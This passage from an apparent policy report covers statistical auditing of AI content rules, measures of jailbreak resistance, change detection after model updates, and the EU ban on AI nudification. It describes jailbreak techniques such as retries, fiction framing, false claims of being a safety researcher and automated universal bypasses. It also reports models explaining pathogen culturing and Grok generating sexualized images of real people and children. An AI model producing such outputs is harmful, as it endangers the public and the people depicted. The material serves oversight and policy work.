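The fourth step extrapolates, so it depends on the normal curve being accurate far from the observed scores. Levy and Perl report that language models often fail the normality check when the alterations are typing errors. They note that the estimates were still close, at 94.44% of altered inputs handled correctly when the true figure was 94.61%. But that error of 0.17 percentage points is larger than the example norm's limit of 0.1%. When the check fails, they can either certify a narrower range of inputs or test every possible alteration, which is rarely practical.

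The margin in the fifth step is also very wide for rare failures. Even if the tools found no failures, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 million inputs to show a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. Levy and Perl's example, a rate below 1 in a billion with 99% confidence, would require about 2 billion billion inputs. They acknowledge that the formula is conservative and could keep safe systems from being certified.

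The case study describes how to certify an automatic braking system but doesn't include tests of a real one. A certificate also wouldn't establish how the system behaves outside the chosen range, whether it resists deliberate attacks, or whether random alterations missed a small region of dangerous inputs. For language models, the more useful part of the proposal is that it separates the political choice of a limit from the measurement. Inspectors could keep that separation and replace RoMA with a plain count of violations.

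### How repeated tests accuse compliant parties

Suppose inspectors test a compliant service every week, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} = 93\%$$

A state that wanted to accuse a rival could simply keep testing and publish the worst result.

Adding replies to an unfinished test causes the same problem. If inspectors check a growing sample five times at even intervals and stop as soon as one check shows an excess, the risk of a false alarm rises from a nominal 5% to about 14%. If they keep checking forever, a false alarm is certain, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. This matters for any agreement that calls for further testing when a result is undetermined.

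One remedy is to divide the 5% among all the planned tests, which leaves about 0.1% for each of 52 weekly tests. With 3,000 replies a week, inspectors would then need 11 violations to find an excess, instead of the 7 they would need if they ran only one test. They would also have to decide at the start how many tests to run, which is difficult if they want to investigate complaints as they arrive.

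### The bettor's stake

A more flexible remedy measures the evidence against the service by how much money an imaginary gambler has after betting against it. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) explain the idea in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. The gambler starts with $1 and bets before seeing each reply. The odds are set so that no betting strategy makes money on average if the service complies.

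Suppose the bettor suspects a violation rate of 0.3%, while the example norm permits 0.1%. Each violation multiplies the stake by 3 (0.3% divided by 0.1%), and each acceptable reply multiplies it by about 0.998 (99.7% divided by 99.9%). If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, these gains and losses cancel out on average. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Inspectors can therefore conclude that the rate exceeds 0.1% when the stake reaches $20, with a total false alarm risk of at most 5%, however often they look and whenever they stop.

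After 3,000 replies, the stake would be:

| Violations | Stake |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | $0.07 |
| 7 | $5.43 |
| 8 | $16.33 |
| 9 | $49.08 |

A single test planned in advance would find an excess at 7 violations, but the bettor needs 9 because they can look at the results at any time.

A long period of compliance can also delay the detection of later violations. After 100,000 replies at exactly the permitted violation rate, the stake is typically so close to zero that it would take about 70,000 replies with a 0.3% violation rate to get back to $1. Zhou and colleagues address this by dividing the original dollar among many possible starting dates. With one equal share for each week of the year, the share for the week when the service got worse starts at about 2 cents. It would reach $20 after about 5,400 replies at the average rate of growth.

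Zhou and colleagues use such bets to let an auditor choose each new request based on all the earlier results. The auditor looks for a *failure mode*, a sufficiently common group of requests on which the system performs below a threshold. The first bet is against the claim that no such group exists, and if it succeeds, the system has failed. The second is against the claim that the auditor's search will find one, and if it succeeds, the system has passed that audit. The second bet can begin only after the auditor has made a fixed number of attempts, since the search might still find a failure mode before then.

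The method was tested on a system that extracts social information, such as a patient's housing situation, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the 83% threshold, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given the categories in advance. In some of the paper's experiments, about 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion.

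Such small samples are enough only when the failure is large. At the average rate of growth, a bettor needs about 17 observations to reach $20 when testing 58% against 83%, but about 2,300 when testing 0.3% against 0.1%. A search for weak spots also can't measure the violation rate over the reference use, so it can prove that violations exceed a limit only if the norm sets separate limits for subgroups.

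Passing such an audit may be only weak evidence that a system is reliable. In a simulation with a deliberately faulty system, search plans fixed in advance often missed the fault, so the system passed. Zhou and colleagues show that passing establishes general reliability only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failure mode the system has. An agreement that accepts clean audits as evidence should therefore require auditors to show that they can find planted faults.

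### Why an update restarts the count

The rule of three applies only if every reply comes from the same system. Suppose inspectors collect 2.9 million clean replies, the provider updates the model, and they collect another 100,000. If they pool the samples, they will conclude that the rate is below 1 in a million. But the current model has produced only 100,000 clean replies, enough to show only that its rate is below about 1 in 33,000. If the provider updates the model every month and each version needs 3 million replies, inspectors will have to grade 36 million replies a year.

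Violations by the old version should still count for the period when it was in service. Otherwise a provider that was about to fail could escape by releasing an update. The bettor's stake can also carry over from one version to the next if the accusation is that the provider exceeded the limit at some point. Reaching $20 would then support that accusation, though it wouldn't show which version was responsible.

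Inspectors can't rely on providers to announce every change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure went undetected for weeks in 2025, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. The paper's method looks for short inputs on which two tokens are nearly tied for the top score. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, so inspectors can send these inputs regularly and watch for a change in the answers. The method needs only the model's output, and it worked on most of the 131 commercial services tested.

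Monitoring is even cheaper when a service also reveals its token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 services for more than four months and compared the probabilities of the first token. Checking one service for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices. The method can detect a single additional training step, but only 23% of the services they could reach on one large platform provided the necessary probabilities.

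These methods show that something changed, but not whether violations became more common. Richter and colleagues' test comes closer to showing that. It sends the same prompts to the certified version and the current one, scores both replies for a behavior such as toxicity, and uses a statistical betting procedure to check whether the scores differ. Inspectors can set a tolerance so that small differences don't count. When the researchers removed the safety training from three small models, the test usually detected the change within hundreds of prompts, and false alarms stayed below 5%. The provider would have to keep the certified version available. A few hundred prompts also couldn't detect a rise from 1 violation in a million to 1 in 100,000.

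*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method for finding changes that nobody thought to look for. One model compares replies from two versions of a language model and proposes differences in plain language. The researchers then test each proposal on new prompts and correct for the number of proposals, so that no more than about 5% of the confirmed differences should be false.

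Requiring a full test after every detected change would be too expensive, because even new hardware can change the outputs. A cheaper arrangement would match the test to the change:

| Event | Response |
| --- | --- |
| New or retrained model | Full test |
| New system prompt, filter, tool, temperature or compression | Comparison with the tested version, then a full test if behavior differs |
| Unannounced change found by monitoring | Explanation from the provider and the same comparison |
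| New language or kind of use | Test of the added requests |
| No known change for a year | Fresh sample |

For norms with very low limits, the comparison in the second and third rows is too weak to rule out a dangerous change. For example, weakening a filter could multiply the rate of the most serious violations without visibly affecting a few hundred ordinary replies. Any change to the model or its safeguards should therefore trigger a full test for those norms.

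## Measuring resistance to deliberate manipulation

The limit of 1 in 1,000 applies to an agreed mix of requests, but an attacker chooses their own. A service that produces one violation per million replies in ordinary use might produce one on nearly every try when an attacker chooses the requests well. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured rate depends on how testers draw out replies, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling plan. Changing any of these changes the measured rate, even if the model stays the same.

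The measured violation rate depends heavily on the choice of requests, even when nobody is attacking the model. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new last reply to past ChatGPT conversations, and forecast that about 8.6 in 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about hate and harassment, 1.8% of replies broke the rules, about 200 times the forecast rate. The two categories don't match exactly, but both figures are for the same model without the product's filters.

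### Retrying

The simplest form of manipulation is to send the same request again. If each try has a probability $p$ of producing a violation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | Tries for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 3,000 |
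| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 30,000 |

An attacker with a 0.1% chance per try needs about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of success, which cost about $11 at the token price used earlier. A violation rate of 0.1% therefore offers almost no protection against someone willing to retry, unless the provider acts to stop retries. If the provider suspends an account after 20 refused requests, the attacker needs about 150 accounts. Suspensions don't change the violation rate per reply, so providers get no credit for them under a norm that limits only that rate.

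The formula works for one request with a known $p$, but it can be badly wrong when $p$ is an average over many requests. Suppose two models each violate a norm in 0.1% of replies to a set of 1,000 forbidden requests. The first has a 0.1% chance of answering any request on each try, while the second always answers one request and never answers the other 999. After trying each request 1,000 times, an attacker will have answers to about 632 requests from the first model and only one from the second.

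Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observed a milder version of this in two older open models. Changing the sampling settings mostly left the average success rate per try at around 20%, but greatly changed how many requests succeeded at least once in 49 tries. Some settings moved many requests from practically no chance of success to a small one. Inspectors who want to know how well a model resists repeated tries therefore have to retry each request and count the successes.

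### Measures of effort

Since the rate under attack depends on the attacker, a norm can instead specify how much effort an attack should take. Two of the measures below use a *general bypass*, a single attack that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI calls this a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the security of AI models, counts an attack as general if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026).

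| Measure | What the testers hold fixed | What they measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success within an attempt budget | requests, attack methods, tries per request | share of requests with at least one violation |
| Expert hours | the team's skills, tools and access | working time until a general bypass |
| Cost per violation | attack methods, prices, definition of success | money spent per success |
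| Time to repair | the reported bypass and its severity | time until the bypass and close variants stop working |

An *attempt budget*, the number of attempts an attacker is allowed, is the easiest of these to standardize. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) states that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time if they have 10 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 6.7%, and an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts. But if half of the requests were easy and the other half impossible, 100 attempts would achieve no more than 10 did, so it would help to report the results for several budgets.

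The sample size for this measure is the number of requests, so sending 60 requests 100 times each without a violation shows only that fewer than 5% of such requests would succeed within the budget. A provider can game the measure by training its model to refuse the requests in the test. The budget also becomes outdated as retrying gets easier. A hundred tries take an evening by hand but a few minutes with a program. In The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reporter describes watching AISI staff send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax.

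*Expert hours* come closer to what a state wants to know about a determined attacker, but they are hard to measure precisely. Suppose a team finds a general bypass after 7 hours. If success is equally likely in every hour, the 95% confidence interval for the average time runs from about 2 to 280 hours. If ten teams average 7 hours, the interval narrows to about 4 to 15 hours. If no team succeeds in $T$ total hours of work, inspectors can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the average is at least $T/3$ hours.

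A provider could inflate the hours by choosing weak testers, or by quietly blocking each promising approach during the test. The result also stops being valid once someone publishes a bypass, because the next attacker can look it up. Automation can also make it outdated. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a limit set in human hours now has to specify which software testers may use.

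*Cost per violation* combines labor, computing and access fees in one number. The drafters have to decide whether it measures the cost of finding a bypass or the cost of each forbidden reply. If an attacker pays $278 to find a bypass and uses it for 1,000 replies, each reply costs about 28 cents plus the price of the tokens. A provider can raise the measured cost by charging testers more for access, and falling computing prices lower it even if the safeguards don't change.

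*Time to repair* is how long the provider takes to fix a bypass. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies dispute the severity of reports, set their own schedules for updates and don't guarantee any action. He heads FAR.AI, which submits such reports, so he has both an interest in the matter and direct experience of it. A provider could meet a repair deadline by blocking only the exact wording in the report, so inspectors should retest with variants. The provider of an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run, can't repair the copies that people already have.

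Deadlines for repairs should be shorter for more serious jailbreaks, and the industry is working on a way to rate them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has published a draft that scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on how much capability it unlocks, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the draft concerns cyberattacks, is open for comment until 21 December and shouldn't yet be relied on. The draft compares each jailbreak with what attackers can already do by other means, so the same jailbreak could score lower in 2028 than in 2026. This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but a treaty would have to state which year's baseline applies.

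### How well current systems resist

AISI has found a general bypass in every system it reports testing. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the forbidden information obtained through these bypasses was nearly as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards. In May 2026, The Indian Express reported that the institute had still found major gaps in every leading model it had tested.

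The effort needed to break some systems has grown. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the older one, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the newer one took more than 7 hours and a newly developed attack. If these were single trials with a constant chance of success per hour, two equally strong systems would show a gap this large in favor of the newer one only about 2% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, though the factor of 40 that AISI reports is very uncertain. AISI also expects a novice would need far longer.

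In 2026, AISI took about six hours to develop a general bypass for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that the bypass worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't confirm that the final version worked. The difference between these six hours and the seven in the biology test isn't evidence of a decline, because the tests covered different subjects.

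FAR.AI's test from July 2026 puts a price on the effort. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on each of four models, covering weapons and cyberattacks:

| Model | General bypasses from random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
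| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The experts found at least six times as many bypasses as the random search, with half as many attacks, so a model's score depends heavily on who is testing it. For the two models that resisted all 1,000 random attacks, the results show only that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks would work. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor and doesn't claim that these models are secure. Callahan, in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit*, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That account is secondhand, but it would be compatible with FAR.AI's result, since AISI's experts develop new attacks and FAR.AI recombined known ones.

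OpenAI states that it spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6. That is about 80 years of work for a single AI processor. The figure shows that the search was serious, but not how long an outsider would need to find a jailbreak that the search missed.

Resistance also varies greatly within a single system. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team (its group of simulated attackers), reported that getting past safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, this year's International AI Safety Report concludes that safeguards are improving, but that attackers can still get around them and open-weight models are especially exposed.

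More capable models have not been reliably harder to break. AISI found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models, and it attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their safeguards. This supports an effort limit, because a provider with a poor result can usually improve it by strengthening its safeguards.

### Why results from different studies don't compare

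Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that people often compare rates that don't measure the same thing. In one published comparison, a new method scored 89% and an established one 31%, but the new method had 392 tries at each request and the established one had a single graded reply. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

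The Microsoft researchers also checked a study that reported an 88% success rate for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on a small open model. They sent each of the study's requests 50 times without a jailbreak, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. They used a different grader, so the comparison is rough, but most of that method's apparent strength may have come from the number of tries.

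Some of the study's supposedly harmful requests weren't harmful either. The researchers judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the study's ten requests about political activities. A high success rate on such requests doesn't show that a model is unsafe. Even with well-chosen requests, grading errors can distort comparisons between systems. In one of the paper's examples, the grader is equally accurate on two equally safe systems but makes different kinds of errors on each, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%.

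Governments have the same difficulty with their own tests. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic objected that the British institute and its American counterpart lacked common standards. Developers' own figures don't solve this. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards generally aren't comparable with its latest ones, because its policies, graders and test sets have changed. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI says that companies have mostly compared each model with its predecessor.

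A shared protocol would have to fix at least the following:

- the forbidden requests, and what counts as a successful answer to each
- the graders, with their error rates measured separately for each system
- the tested configuration, including filters and account suspensions
- the attackers' skills, software and knowledge of the system
- the budget of tries, hours or money, and how many successes make a general bypass
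- when a test stops, and whether the provider may change the system before then

A failed attack can be very weak evidence that a system is safe. Kaur argues that a test has to separate safe systems from unsafe ones. If an attack breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a failure multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. If it still breaks 90% of unsafe systems but also breaks 85% of safe ones, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. Inspectors should therefore test their attacks on systems they already know to be weak or strong.

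A fixed protocol also becomes outdated quickly, because providers will train their models to withstand the attacks in it. This training is useful up to a point, since most people will try known attacks. But a model that withstands every attack in the protocol could still be vulnerable to slightly different ones. The parties could keep one part of the protocol public and unchanged, to compare systems over time, and have inspectors write a new secret part for each round. Running both parts on the same reference systems would show whether a new round was harder than the last.

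### A norm in two parts

The parties could combine a rate limit for ordinary use with an effort limit for manipulated use:

1. In each quarter, the true violation rate over the reference use must not exceed 1 in 1,000.
2. Under the agreed protocol, a qualified team must have at most a 50% chance of finding a general bypass within 8 hours of work.

The 8-hour figure is an example, close to the best result AISI has published for biology. A requirement to withstand every attack would have the same flaw as a zero limit on violations, since every system AISI reports testing would fail it. For dangerous weapons, states would want far more than 8 hours.

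Ten teams working separately could test the second part. If each had a 50% chance of success, nine or more would succeed only about 1% of the time, so that result would be good evidence that the system is too weak. Likewise, one success or none would be good evidence that it is strong enough. Two to eight successes would be inconclusive, and more teams would be needed. The test would take at most 80 hours of work, much less than grading 20,000 replies by hand.

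The second part also needs a grace period. Once someone publishes a bypass, every team can find it within minutes, so a provider's compliant system can fail the same day. The norm could give providers, for example, 14 days to repair a published or reported bypass, and count a breach only if the bypass still works after that. Open-weight models would need a different rule, because providers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

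In a borderline case, a user states once, in plain words, that they work on biosafety and asks how to culture a dangerous pathogen. The model explains how. Nothing in the conversation shows whether the user was telling the truth.

Models respond to what users claim about themselves. Tech against Terrorism, a London group, tested 134 models with 627 requests that a terrorist planning an attack would need answered. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that users who said they were terrorists got a usable answer just under 2% of the time, while users who said they were safety researchers got one 16.9% of the time.

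Under the example norm, the explanation is a violation no matter who the user is, because the norm forbids the reply itself. If the parties want real researchers to get such answers, they should exempt users whose identity the provider has verified, since anyone can claim to be a researcher.

It is harder to decide whether the request belongs to ordinary or manipulated use. Suppose inspectors find 35 violations in a sample of 20,000 replies from real traffic, 10 of them after unverified claims of this kind. With all 35, the service exceeds the limit even if the accuser has to prove it. With 25, the result is undetermined. Intent can't settle the classification, because nobody can observe it. A workable default is to treat a request as ordinary if a sincere user could plausibly have sent the same words. The biosafety request would then count toward the rate, while a request in disguised wording,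 or the fiftieth repetition after 49 refusals, would not. (Whether the provider should have foreseen a lie is a separate legal question.)

Such requests would barely affect whether a model meets the rate limit. If 1 request in 10,000 were of this kind and the model answered 16.9% of them, they would add fewer than 2 violations per 100,000 replies, against a limit of 100. The effort limit is much more sensitive to them. If each try had a 16.9% chance of success on every such request, eight tries at each would succeed on 77% of the requests, enough for a general bypass by FAR.AI's definition. Any competent team would find that bypass in its first hour. The 16.9% is an average over many models and requests, so the rate for one model could be very different, but the ten teams' tests would show whether it is.

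Like the Chinese standard, the two-part norm would need a limit on refusals of legitimate requests, such as a hospital's question about disinfecting a laboratory. *FORTRESS* (2025) pairs each of its 500 expert-written adversarial requests with a harmless version to measure such refusals. Inspectors could send both versions in the same test.

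## Dividing responsibility between provider and user

Even if inspectors know how often a service violates the norm and how much effort a jailbreak takes, they may not know who is responsible for a particular violation. If a user worked for hours to get a forbidden reply, the provider will blame the user. Whether that defense succeeds depends on the kind of duty the norm places on the provider.

### Duties of result and duties of conduct

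A *duty of result* requires someone to bring about or prevent an outcome, while a *duty of conduct* requires them to take adequate steps toward that end. A courier who guarantees delivery by Friday breaches a duty of result if the parcel arrives on Saturday, however hard the courier tried. A doctor usually owes a duty of conduct, and does not breach it if a patient dies after competent treatment.

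Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to culture a dangerous pathogen and gets a refusal. The user then gives the question to a character in a spy novel and keeps rewriting the scene. On the fortieth attempt, the model explains the procedure. The reply is a violation, but whether the provider is in breach depends on the wording of its duty:

| What the provider must do | Does this reply put it in breach? | Evidence that decides |
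| --- | --- | --- |
| Ensure that the model never gives such a reply | Yes | The reply itself |
| Keep the violation rate in ordinary use at or below 1 in 1,000 | No, because a fortieth disguised attempt is not ordinary use | A graded sample |
| Take reasonable steps to prevent such replies | Only if its precautions were inadequate | Test results, filters, earlier reports of the same trick |

The first two are duties of result, although the second concerns a rate rather than a single reply. A minimum on the effort a jailbreak must take is also a duty of result, since a provider could try hard and still fail to meet it.

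Outsiders can check a duty of result without seeing inside the company, which matters when the inspectors come from a rival state. To check a duty of conduct, they need internal records, and a provider can compile impressive records for a badly protected model. But a duty of result that tolerates some violations can miss neglect that only a duty of conduct covers. A provider could learn of a trick that always works, do nothing about it, and stay under the limit of 1 in 1,000 because few people use the trick.

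The EU's new ban on AI-generated sexual imagery contains elements of both duties. Its drafters had a recent case in mind.

### The Grok images

Shortly before Christmas 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gained a button for editing images. According to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*, the button worked on any picture on X, and some users had Grok partly or completely remove people's clothes. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users needed only a picture and a few words to do this. Users had Grok undress children in pictures and put them in sexualized positions, and at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse spread on X.

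The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images between 29 December and 8 January (444, *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata*, 2026). That is roughly 190 a minute. The estimate is not a count of violations under the later ban, because many of the images showed women in bikinis, which the ban does not necessarily cover (Seck and Maier, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, 2026).

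Users didn't need a jailbreak, so whatever safeguards Grok had at the time failed against plainly worded requests. X announced restrictions in January. Politico found that they did not apply to people using Grok's built-in assistant, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on 'Nudification' Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026). Reuters also found that Grok still produced sexualized images on request, even when users said the person had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* reports that finding and further restrictions on Grok that the British media regulator Ofcom disclosed in October.

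Regulators opened investigations quickly but have been slow to decide them. Ofcom opened one in January 2026 and by October was deciding whether X had met its legal duties. The European Commission also opened one in January, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That investigation was still unresolved in early December, when Vergnolle called it a critical stress test for the law. A separate investigation began under EU data protection law. Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes* reports that 61 data protection authorities from around the world issued a joint statement in February on AI-generated images of real people.

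The DSA imposes duties of conduct on the largest platforms, including a duty to assess the risks of a new feature before launching it. Seck and Maier infer from the large number of images that X probably made no such assessment in good faith. This inference is fair when plain requests succeed on this scale, but it would be much weaker for a rare violation, which even a careful assessment could miss.

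The DSA also applies only to online platforms and search engines, so it doesn't cover the makers of stand-alone "nudification" apps. 444 cites research that counted an average of more than 40 million unique visitors a month across 181 such sites. Michael McNamara, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the ban, said legislators saw a chance to fill a gap in the law (Euronews, 2026). They agreed on the ban on 7 May, as part of a package of amendments to the AI Act.

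### When the ban applies to a provider

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text of these amendments, Regulation 2026/1744. The amendments add two kinds of system to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices: those that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and those that generate child sexual abuse material. A new Article 5(1a) limits the circumstances in which providers are prohibited from putting such systems on the market or into service.

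In the first case, generating the material is the system's *intended purpose*. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents (Future of Life Institute, *Article 5*). An authority can therefore often prove the intended purpose from the provider's own words. For example, if an app advertises that it undresses strangers, the authority doesn't have to measure how often it succeeds.

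The second case covers general image tools, which have other purposes but can also produce the forbidden material. The authority has to establish all of the following:

1. Features of the system, such as its training, capabilities or interface, make the forbidden material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
2. Reaching that outcome doesn't require significant technical modification.
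3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the outcome reliably, with allowance for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that someone has observed or reported.

The Irish law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) stresses that a model's capabilities alone do not make it illegal. A model that can draw nude figures stays legal if adequate safeguards keep it from undressing real people in images.

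*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use against the intended purpose that a provider should have expected from ordinary human behavior. Since the Grok images, any provider of a photo editor should expect people to ask it to remove clothes. It is harder to say which ways around a refusal are foreseeable. Providers have known for years that users hide requests in fiction, so they should expect new stories that use the same trick. A new technique that took specialists days to develop is harder to foresee, at least until someone publishes it.

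The article doesn't define "reproducible", its least clear word. The more sensible reading is that other people can get the forbidden material again within a reasonable number of tries, since requiring the same request to produce it nearly every time would excuse a model that produced it half the time. Someone still has to say how many tries are reasonable. An inspector has a 97% chance of at least one success in five tries if a request succeeds half the time, but would need hundreds of tries for the same chance if it succeeds 1% of the time.

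The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban on 2 December, the day the ban took effect, and will take comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The draft supplements the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices. Until the Commission adopts a final version, any reading of "reproducible" or of what testing a provider must do is provisional. For now, William Fry refers companies to the regulation's recitals.

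### What counts as an adequate safeguard

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs in which the EU's legislators give their reasons for a law. They don't bind anyone by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the law's articles. Under Recital 12, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, adequate safeguards must keep up with the state of the art and must demonstrably prevent the forbidden material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

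The second condition is more lenient than the article, which requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material. If a court took that phrase literally, the ban would allow almost no failures, and Seck and Maier note that no safeguard can stop every such image. The recital implies that some rate of failure is tolerated but doesn't specify it.

The recital gives examples of safeguards for every stage of a system's life. A provider can remove sexual images from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter requests and outputs, detect abusive accounts, and let people report images. It can also restrict use in its terms of service, but William Fry doubts that contract terms alone would be adequate. The firm advises providers to keep a written assessment of whether forbidden output is foreseeable and reproducible, evidence of their safeguards and tests, and a process for handling reports.

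The word "demonstrably" makes testing part of the duty, because a provider that has never tested its filter can't demonstrate that it works, even if the filter was expensive. Suppose a provider sends its editor 3,000 varied requests to undress people, using photographs of consenting volunteers as if they were strangers. If every request fails, the rule of three puts the success rate for requests of that kind below 0.1%. The authority can then argue about whether 0.1% is low enough or whether the requests were too easy to block, which is more useful than arguing about whether the provider meant well.

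Adequate safeguards must also withstand reasonably foreseeable circumvention that requires no significant technical modification, so a provider can't blame every jailbreak on the user. Under the recital, the provider should take reasonable corrective measures once someone has observed or reported a circumvention. Which measures are reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system. A provider that runs its model behind a website can track misuse and change the filter for everyone, which the provider of an open model can't do.

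Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has described the rule mainly as a duty of conduct. *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* reports her warning that the Commission would hold providers to account if they did not make sufficient efforts. The text requires somewhat more than effort, because a diligent provider whose safeguards plainly don't work would still fail the recital's second condition.

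### Deployers and private users

A company that uses an AI system (a deployer) breaks the ban only if it uses the system to make the forbidden material. Recital 12 excludes accidents and protects a deployer that uses a badly safeguarded system for lawful work. An advertising agency that asks for a beach scene and gets a nude image of a recognizable actress is therefore not in breach, although the provider may be.

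If the agency wanted that image and tricked the system into making it, the agency is in breach. The provider may be in breach too, so the authority still has to ask whether the trick was foreseeable and the safeguards adequate.

Most of the people who misused Grok would fall outside this rule, because private individuals are not deployers under the Act. According to William Fry, national criminal law still largely governs their conduct. From 2027, an EU directive on violence against women will make it a crime throughout the Union to produce such material and then make it public, according to Seck and Maier.

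Both providers and deployers risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and The Brussels Times reports that individuals can complain to them or go directly to court.

### Five hard cases

The following cases apply the rule to an imaginary photo editor that a provider offers in the EU. The verdicts are interpretations of the text, since the ban is days old and no court has interpreted it.

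#### A plain request that succeeds half the time

A user uploads a photograph of a clothed colleague and asks the editor to undress her. It refuses about half of such requests and carries out the rest.

This is the easiest case because the request is foreseeable, anyone can repeat the result within a few tries, and nobody has modified anything. The provider may show that its filter halved the success rate, but a user who gets a refusal can just try again. A safeguard that fails half the time isn't reliable, and it is hard to see how it could "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood. The provider is in breach whether or not the user is guilty of a crime.

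#### Success after 5,000 retries

Another user uses a small program to repeat the same request until it succeeds, on the 5,000th try. If the tries were independent, the best estimate of the chance per try is 1 in 5,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 1,400. Even if 1 in 5,000 is right, an inspector who sends the request up to 5,000 times has only a 63% chance of getting another image.

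The provider will argue that this isn't a reproducible outcome, and that its safeguards work well because the model refused 4,999 times. Both arguments have some force. But the retries required no technical modification, and using a program to repeat a request is among the most foreseeable kinds of misuse. The recital's examples include abuse detection and usage restrictions. A provider that let one account send the same refused request 5,000 times apparently either lacked both or ignored them. Its defense would be much stronger if it suspended accounts after 20 refusals and the user got around this with 250 accounts.

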